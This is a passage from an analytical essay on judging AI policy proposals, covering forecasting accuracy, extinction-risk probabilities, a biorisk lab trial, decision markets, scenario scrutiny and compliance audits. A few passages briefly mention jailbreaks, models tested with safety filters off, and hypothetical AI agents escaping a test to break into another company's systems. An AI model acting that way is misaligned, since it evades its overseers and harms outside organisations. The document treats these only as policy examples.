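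Other forecasts were accurate or overestimated progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that many readers thought extreme, was too fast, but not by much. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. The February figure depended on averaging by category; averaging individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

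The existential risk tournament is a better test than any of these, because the organisers fixed the questions in 2022 and collected probabilities from 169 experts and superforecasters. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's review, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. They included four AI benchmarks, on which the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

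| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The average log penalty on these four questions is about 1.6 for the experts and 2.6 for the superforecasters, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, experts expected 0.60, and the actual figure was 0.01. So the record doesn't support a general rule that forecasters underrate technology.

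Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Those methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

The most important result for policy is that forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about each of the risks by 2100. The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose view of catastrophic risk to trust, but so far it hasn't. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

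### What nobody can validate yet

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American policy research organisation RAND, examined forecasts of when AGI will arrive. It found that estimates from surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models had all moved earlier, but that nobody could check how reliable any of them were. AGI's arrival is a single event that hasn't happened, so no forecast of its date has proved correct. Success on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. AI researchers know the subject but lack forecasting skill, while superforecasters have the skill but lack knowledge of the subject, and there is no evidence on how to weigh one group's forecasts against the other's. The review cites an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which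 experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions.

Some influential forecasts rely on models that mostly come from one person or a small team, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce these models or test their assumptions. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one large survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific arrival dates as weak ones.

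Forecasts can also change what they predict. Optimistic ones attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones may slow it. The standard example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry built its technology plans around it, and Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep that pace. Sarma and colleagues don't think this effect is necessarily bad, since a shared expectation can help people coordinate.

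Scores are harder to interpret when a forecast can influence the outcome, and no scoring rule corrects for this. Suppose a respected forecaster announces a 60 per cent chance that thieves will steal a frontier model's weights within a year, the developers improve their security, and no theft occurs. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent, although the warning may have been correct when it was made and may have prevented the theft. Moore's Law, by contrast, scored better because the industry worked to make it come true.

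### Can anyone score a probability of extinction?

Forecasters might live to see whether AGI arrives when they predicted, but nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore such probabilities. (This Narayanan is not the lead author of the CSET study.) They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with the accident records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with counts of smaller impacts to estimate the risk from a giant asteroid, but there is no such theory of technological progress and its governance. The third is personal judgement, which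 varies enormously between forecasters. In the existential risk tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

A good track record might be a reason to trust a forecaster's judgement without an explanation, as people do with experienced election forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no feasible track record could expose someone who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and a large supply of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports ε = 0.01 whenever the true probability is lower than that.

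In their calculation, the floor matters only for questions with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those questions, F's average advantage is on the order of ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, it is on the order of ε² (one in 10,000) and ε³ (one in a million). Luck makes scores vary far more than that. The variance between questions is about 0.1, so an average over *N* questions has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/*N*). Detecting F's advantage therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions (100 million) under the log score, or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

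These numbers depend on an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that F and G answer different sets of questions. Most of the variation then comes from luck on questions where they would have given the same answer. If they answer the same questions, as people in a tournament do, their scores are identical on 99 per cent of them and that luck cancels out. What matters is the difference between their scores on each question. For F to have a 95 per cent chance of finishing ahead, the required number is roughly

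*N* ≈ 1.645² × (variance of the difference) / (average difference)².

Under the log score, the average difference and its variance are both about ε²/4, so *N* ≈ 2.7 × 4/ε², or about 108,000. Under the Brier score, the average is about ε³/3 and the variance about ε⁴/3, which gives about 81,000. Either rule therefore requires roughly 100,000 questions. That is a thousand times fewer than 100 million, but still far more than the 38 the tournament had resolved, and more than any human forecaster could answer.

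Most of those 100,000 questions are also wasted, because F and G agree on them. A contest limited to events with a true probability below 1 per cent would need only about 1,000 questions. That is a lot of work but possible, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a tendency to overestimate rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". Their case rests on the lack of events comparable to extinction by AI, and this argument is strong, because skill at predicting other rare events, such as dam failures, may not carry over.

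They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. The log score may also push estimates up, since its penalty for giving too little probability to a rare event has no limit. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of the plausible range. That seems wrong, because a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean, as one of their footnotes says. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million should report about 0.5 per cent. This is far above the lower figure, but it is the right probability to use in a decision.

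The rest of the argument is about legitimacy. They write that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions has to justify the risk estimates behind them. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Who bears the burden of proof is a value judgement that a better scoring rule wouldn't settle.

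Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give numbers make forecasts anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. Numbers can be compared and updated, while words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people. Hickman's example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Commentators were still contradicting one another that month, but the combined forecast on Metaculus had risen from 34 per cent in mid-December to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February.

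Wars are much more common than extinctions, so the example shows little about AI. More interestingly, Hickman argues that people who disagree about the risk of extinction should also disagree about what will happen before it. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1 per cent, while a worried person puts them at 10 per cent and 80 per cent. If the attack happens, the sceptic has to revise their views much more. Hickman says the sceptic would move to one in a thousand, but that is inconsistent with the starting figures. The new estimate can be at most one in a million divided by 1 per cent, which is one in 10,000. A sceptic who would become more worried than that must have started with a figure that was too low, and nobody would have noticed the error if neither person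 had given numbers.

It is less clear whether the approach can identify who judges extinction risk better. Hickman suggests trusting people less if AI progress keeps surprising them, which is sensible for claims about AI progress. But the tournament has so far shown no link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about extinction risk, though 38 questions spread over several subjects are a weak test.

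### Forecasting milestones instead

Both sides of this dispute see a use for questions about nearer events. Hickman thinks forecasting extinction is mainly valuable because it helps policymakers recognise the events that would come before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because these are neither unique nor rare and success in forecasting some is evidence about forecasts of others. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, which can give forecasters feedback that questions about extinction can't. They cite an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the AI experts had improved, while the superforecasters still underestimated it.

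Milestones precise enough to score may not matter much. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus give AI a 96 per cent chance of reaching "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The resolution criteria define parity by performance in graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it is almost useless to a policymaker, since exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers. A more useful milestone for an incident-reporting law might be the number of times in a year that an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems, as counted by a named body. This would be harder to define than an exam score, but it is much closer to the law's purpose.

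### Choosing a rule

A legislator can learn from a well-scored forecast roughly how likely an event is and how soon it might come, as long as the forecaster's record covers similar questions over similar periods. That can help in deciding which problems deserve attention first, but it doesn't show that any particular rule would help. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening is little help in judging whether a given action would change that probability. A security rule that would lower a 20 per cent risk of theft to 5 per cent may well be worth adopting, but one that would lower it only to 19 per cent probably isn't. The original forecast and its score would be the same in both cases, so the legislator needs two conditional forecasts, one with the rule and one without it.

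People who forecast AI itself accurately may still be wrong about its effects on society, which rules often address. The forecasters in Todd's review badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A government that had brought forward a retraining programme because it correctly saw that FrontierMath scores were rising would have prepared for a large effect on employment that has not occurred.

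The record of AI forecasts is most directly useful for timing. A legislature that scheduled a rule for the year in which the median forecaster expected some capability would often have been late. Todd suggests a rough correction for AI company leaders' forecasts, which is to expect what they say will happen in six months to take six to 18 months. That would have worked well over the past 18 months, but it assumes that the same groups will keep making the same errors, and Steinhardt's AI researchers had begun to correct theirs within a year.

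## Expert estimates and scenarios of what a rule would do

A legislator who wants forecasts with and without a rule usually has to ask people for their judgement, because nobody has tried the rule yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is one of the larger attempts to collect such judgements. LLMs, or large language models, are the type of AI behind chatbots. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that estimate would change under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

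| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to protect their models against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The other was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. By the median expert's figures, the dangerous skill adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or about nine-tenths of that increase.

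That is much more definite than what most proposals offer, but it is hard to check. A year without an epidemic would fit an estimate of 0.4 per cent almost as well as one of 1.25 per cent. The experts' forecasts about AI itself were easier to check. Most expected AI to match the virologists between 2030 and 2040, but within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so.

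The early arrival also provides a check on the conditional estimate. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3 per cent, and the risk given the test result at 1.5 per cent, can't think the result more than 20 per cent likely, since 20 per cent of 1.5 is 0.3. Once the result was in, the same person should have moved to about 1.5 per cent. Yet when the institute put nearly the same question about 2028 to a panel of 77 some months later, the median answer was again 0.3 per cent. The two panels differed, and some members of the later one may not have heard about o3. Experts may also give a test score more weight when it is hypothetical than when it has been achieved. Whatever the explanation, the 1.5 per cent looks unreliable as a guide to what experts would believe once the result was in, and there is no obvious reason to trust the 0.4 per cent more.

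### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The panel of 77 also predicted the result of an experiment already under way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. The researchers, most of whom worked at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, a stocked laboratory and almost no instructions. The preregistered main measure was the share of each group that completed three core tasks. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which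 group had produced them.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected.

| Forecasters (median) | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
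| **Result** | **6.6%** (5 of 76) | **5.2%** (4 of 77) |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, though, so the differences between groups of forecasters are noisy, and none was statistically significant. The trial's designers also overestimated how well beginners would do. They chose the number of participants on the assumption that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it.

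The participants were also poor judges of how much AI helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Which effects the trial excludes

Four successes against five is very little information, however many people took part. The usual way to compare the groups is the risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, which was 0.79. Its uncertainty depends mainly on the number of successes. The approximate standard error of its logarithm is

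√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65,

and nearly all of that comes from the 1/4 and the 1/5. Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. The same counts give ranges for the other quantities in the table below, by the standard methods of Wilson (for a single rate) and Newcombe (for a difference).

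| Quantity | Median forecast | Result | 95% range | Forecast excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 12% | 6.6% | 2.8% to 14.5% | No |
| Success with AI | 27% | 5.2% | 2.0% to 12.6% | Yes |
| Difference | +15 points | −1.4 points | −10 to +7 points | Yes |
| Risk ratio | 2.25 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | No |

The forecast of 27 per cent was clearly wrong. If it had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. But the trial did not rule out the forecasters' implied ratio, that AI would slightly more than double a beginner's chances. The ratio may matter more than the difference to a policymaker concerned with how many dangerous people could succeed, because doubling a small success rate doubles that number. Nor does the trial prove that the AI of 2025 gave beginners no help. It had only a 36 per cent chance of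 detecting a doubling of the odds of success, Hong and colleagues calculate.

Some of the other results point towards a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, which most people managed, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers built that model after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. Still, it suggests that a large effect, such as a fivefold increase, is very unlikely for the AI models and beginners in the study.

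### How the result changed people's minds

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the 77 forecasters the result of the trial and asked them again how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

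A small change is defensible because the trial measured only one of many steps towards an outbreak, and a person who already thought that few attackers would rely on a chatbot had little reason to change their estimate. The panel did treat that step as relevant, since its members said that their median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found 25 per cent success with AI and 5 per cent without it. But the first survey also showed that the forecasters disagreed widely about the other steps. A quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold gap that no result about beginners in a laboratory could close.

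The estimates were much closer together in the second survey, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the forecasters had by then seen one another's answers as well as the result. For a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, the middle half of their estimates for the success rate with AI ran from 6 to 7.5 per cent, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Chance alone would typically move the result by about three percentage points in either direction, so the estimates were much closer to one another than any forecaster could expect to be to the result.

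The forecasters may have been wrong to settle on a figure so close to the old result. The trial used models from mid-2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in its last weeks. AI has advanced a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The forecasters had also underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test about laboratory work, and overestimated how much it would help a beginner do the work. A regulator who corrected only for the underestimate, by assuming that AI is always ahead of the forecasts, would have made the overestimate worse.

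### Laws pass in worlds that already differ

The trial could isolate the effect of AI because it assigned access at random. Nobody assigns laws at random, so even experts who accurately forecast how likely an event is in the futures where a law passes (a conditional forecast) could be wrong about what the law changes (an effect claim). An event can be more likely in those futures even though the law itself makes it less likely.

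Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely futures. In 2,000 of them skilled thieves are trying to steal the weights of frontier models, and in the other 8,000 hardly anyone is. A security law would halve the chance of a theft, from 20 to 10 per cent in the dangerous futures and from 2 to 1 per cent in the calm ones. Legislators can partly foresee the danger, so they pass the law in 70 per cent of the dangerous futures but only 10 per cent of the calm ones.

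| | Futures with the law | Thefts | Futures without the law | Thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,400 | 140 | 600 | 120 |
| Calm | 800 | 8 | 7,200 | 144 |
| All | 2,200 | 148 (6.7%) | 7,800 | 264 (3.4%) |

A forecaster who knew all these numbers would correctly put the chance of theft at 6.7 per cent if the law passes and 3.4 per cent if it doesn't. A legislator who read the difference as the law's effect would conclude that the law roughly doubles the risk. In fact, the law halves it, from 5.6 per cent if it passed in no future to 2.8 per cent if it passed in every future. The conditional forecasts mislead because the law is more likely to pass in futures where the danger is greater. The bias can also make a law look better than it is. If the countries that adopt AI security rules are mostly well-run countries that would have few thefts without them, the forecasts will make the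 effects of good government look like effects of the rules.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question about safeguards avoided part of this problem by telling respondents to assume the same dangerous skill with and without the safeguards. But respondents could still imagine different reasons for the safeguards. One might assume that the major economies had made screening compulsory after a terrible scare, and another that they had done so because governments were cooperating unusually well. The first would expect more epidemics than the second, for reasons unrelated to screening. A better question would fix the reason for the law as well as the state of AI: "Suppose a coin toss on 1 January decides whether the bill becomes law. What is the chance of an epidemic if it does, and if it doesn't?" Because the coin toss is unrelated to anything else that affects the chance of an epidemic,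 the difference between the two answers is the respondent's estimate of the law's effect.

Sometimes a policymaker needs the conditional forecast. Parry and colleagues asked about an imagined repeat of the trial to find out how worried people should be on learning its result, not because anyone thought the result would cause an outbreak. How worried people should be also matters for a law that requires action when a risk estimate exceeds a threshold.

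Even with the coin-toss wording, only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because the law either takes effect or it doesn't. A forecaster with an excellent record on the scored forecasts might have been badly wrong about the law's effect, and the record wouldn't show it.

### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2000 that governments should get such estimates from betting markets. Under the system he calls futarchy, voters would choose the goals, and officials would adopt a policy when traders expected it to serve those goals better than the alternative. For the security law, officials would open two markets in a contract that pays $1 if thieves steal a model. Bets in the first market would be refunded if the law failed, and bets in the second if it passed. The prices would show traders' estimates of the chance of theft with the law and without it.

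In the example above, the contracts would trade at about 6.7 cents and 3.4 cents, and officials who compared them would reject a law that halves the number of thefts. The traders would have made no error, and both prices would be perfectly calibrated, so prediction markets' good record of calibration does not protect against this mistake.

Hanson replies that the distortion appears only when decision-makers know something that traders don't. If traders knew as much about the danger as the legislators, prices would already reflect it. They would be 10 cents with the law and 20 cents without it in a dangerous future, or 1 cent and 2 cents in a calm one, so they would favor the law in both cases. He therefore suggests letting officials trade on what they know, announcing the decision time shortly beforehand, and making a small share of decisions at random.

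Critics doubt that the first two measures are enough. In *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that prices will reflect whatever traders expect the decision to reveal, and that only a random decision reliably removes this effect. In AI policy, the people who decide often know more than traders do. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, brief governments on dangers they don't disclose to the public.

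The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that traders can also profit from false reports if officials always pick the option with the better price. A trader can misreport on one option so that officials choose the other, on which the trader stands to win. Bets on the rejected option are refunded, so the trader loses no money on the false report. Yiling Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that traders reliably have a reason to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen and payments are larger for the unlikely choices. If officials adopt an option with a poor price one time in a hundred, bets on it must pay a hundred times as much when they do.

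Both lines of criticism lead to the same remedy, which is to make some decisions at random. A city that runs hundreds of small programmes could accept that, but a legislature is much less likely to pass or drop a national licensing law because a lottery required it. An agency that is willing to decide at random can also often learn the effect of a small rule directly, by comparing the cases that got it with the cases that didn't. Markets would add most where an agency has many similar decisions to make and needs an estimate before any results are in. Few decisions about frontier AI fit that description, so for now these markets seem a poor source of evidence on AI laws. The dispute does show, however, that conditional questions need careful wording.

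### Scenario scrutiny

Experts can also work out what a rule would do without giving probabilities. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, asks people who propose a policy to write a plausible, concrete story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests.

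The group thinks many proposals would fail if examined this way. A call for "democratic, multinational development" of artificial general intelligence may turn out to be only pleasant words, because the person making it can't describe who would do what. A plan to retrain workers, as governments did in earlier waves of automation, relies on a bad analogy if AI can also do the new jobs. "Beat China" leaves out what the winner should do in the year or so before China catches up. A treaty may seem workable only because its author forgot that countries in a race will look for ways out of it.

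A policy can also miss the main problem. The group's example is legal liability for AI companies. In the story *AI 2027*, an American company must decide whether to keep using a powerful system that may not share its goals, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that decision. But the result depends heavily on the choice of story, since someone mainly worried about criminals misusing AI could write one in which liability does a great deal of good. The group accepts this, and says that this kind of scrutiny suits grand plans better than modest improvements. It suggests that someone proposing a modest policy find a story in which the policy matters, then ask how far that story departs from the future they expect.

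California's incident-reporting duty is modest in that sense, but a one-page scenario might still have improved it. Suppose that in 2025 someone had written: "AI agents escape a test and break into another company's systems. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small. The developer's lawyers read the definition of a critical safety incident." The scenario should have ended with the developer filing a report, but under the definition in SB 53 the lawyers could reasonably have advised against it. Legislators would have found the gap a year before the Hugging Face breach exposed it. They would not have needed a forecast, because the rule handled this kind of event badly however likely it was.

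The AI Futures Project admits that scenario writing has drawbacks. Readers can't tell which details a scenario's authors are confident about or which ones the argument depends on, so they may argue over minor points. A scenario also takes longer to read than a list of principles, and writing one can make its authors overconfident while they remain confused about parts they passed over. The group considers the greatest danger to be anchoring, or giving too much weight to the one future described. Psychologists have found that people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, and a detailed story makes its events easy to imagine.

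That error could be large. A story with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the steps before it, has only an 11 per cent chance of happening. Each added step makes the story less probable, even though it makes it more convincing. The group's answer is to write several scenarios with different starting points and to prefer policies that do well in most of them. The British government does something similar in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which gives policymakers five futures to test their assumptions against. This approach, called scenario planning, explores what might happen, whereas scenario scrutiny examines one plan for faults.

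The AI Futures Project applied its method to a plan of its own in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, summarizes the plan as an arms-control deal that lets each country take its time on safety without fearing that the other will race ahead.

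Writing the scenario changed the plan at least once. The authors wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They then realised that neither country could trust such an agreement without technology to check that the other was complying, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. This is the best evidence for the method so far, though it comes from the people who promote it.

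A story can pass its authors' scrutiny and still rest on assumptions they didn't notice. One reader of the announcement praised the detail but objected that the plan seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will see AI much as the safety community does, as a race with China towards superintelligence. The same reader asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies, given the companies' unpopularity and the government's legal power. Authors can easily miss such assumptions if they check only whether each actor follows its incentives, because they also decide what the actors believe.

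Failing the test is evidence against a proposal, but it isn't decisive, because a different author might have found a workable story. Passing is weaker evidence in the proposal's favor. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A client should require a blueprint, but shouldn't hire every builder who provides one.

### Judging proposals by reading them

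Funders, officials and committees usually read proposals and pick the one that seems best, without a panel of forecasters or a detailed scenario. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experienced readers agree when they choose this way among proposals for AI safety research, and whether AI models can match them. Research proposals differ from laws, but both describe work that nobody has done yet.

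A language model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and said how confident they were. To measure agreement, the team checked whether one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the opposite pair. Before discussion, the preferences matched 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

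After discussion, agreement was 68 per cent among the judgements that researchers held with strong confidence, which made up less than a fifth of the total. Agreement across all judgements was 49 per cent, slightly lower than before discussion. The improvement among the confident judgements came from discussion and selection together. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which the researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that researchers agree 77 per cent of the time.

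So the 77 per cent figure covers only the comparisons that experts found easiest. On the rest, the choice between two proposals depended largely on who read them. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that this was too short for a considered opinion, and that the models had used little computing effort and had no web search. Official reviewers may take longer, but many policy summaries are read for ten minutes or less.

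AI models did worse. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs. Nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Part of the problem was that some models changed their stated probability by as much as 25 points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

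The test treats the researchers' preferences as the correct answers, and nobody carried out the research to see which ideas worked, so the results don't show who is right about the proposals. A model that disagreed with the researchers would get the same score whether it was wrong or had identified something they missed.

AI does much better when it can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed an experiment, a separate program ran it and reported the results, and the model then designed the next one. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt by a human expert on each problem. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat that standard and needed less than half as much computing for its experiments to reach the same score (a factor of 2.3, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37). The two tests differ too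 much to compare their scores directly, but Opus 5.5 could abandon an idea as soon as an experiment went badly, while a reader choosing between two written proposals has no results to learn from.

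## Checking whether organisations follow a procedure

After a rule takes effect, researchers have usually been able to count the organisations that published proof of compliance, but not to find out what the others were doing. Their checks have therefore been incomplete, even though compliance looks like the easiest part of a proposal to check. It concerns what organisations have already done, so researchers don't need to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

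### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Apple, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft, but nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and looked for evidence in documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving 480 scores each, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

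The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. But a zero means only that the team found no sufficient document. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did, and they have good reason not to publish details of their security that could help thieves.

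High scores could be misleading too. The average score for watermarking AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, partly because half the companies made no models that generate them and passed automatically. Some promises were so vague that almost any action fulfilled them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

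That vagueness also made the scoring less reliable. The two researchers agreed on 76 per cent of scores before discussion. If each awarded the point about 53 per cent of the time, they would have agreed on about half the scores by chance, so 76 per cent is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

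### A missing report with seven explanations

A law can require the proof that the White House did not ask for. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Every year, an independent auditor must compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must post the results online and tell applicants that it uses the software.

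*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search for these documents in the autumn of 2023. The researchers had 155 students look through the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings, contacted the employers, and ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (5 per cent) had posted an audit report.

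The other 95 per cent may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. The law could cover only one of two employers that use identical software. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing document is a violation. They list seven possible explanations, each of which would take different evidence to confirm.

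| Why nobody finds a document | Has the employer broken the law? | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't use such software | No | A list of the software it uses |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its software | Depends on how it makes decisions | Hiring records and interviews with recruiters |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its software | Asking the employer |
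| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the software | The date it began using the software |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes | The auditor's records |
| It sends its notices by post or email | No, as far as notices are concerned | Applying for a job |
| It posted the document somewhere obscure | Possibly | A longer search |

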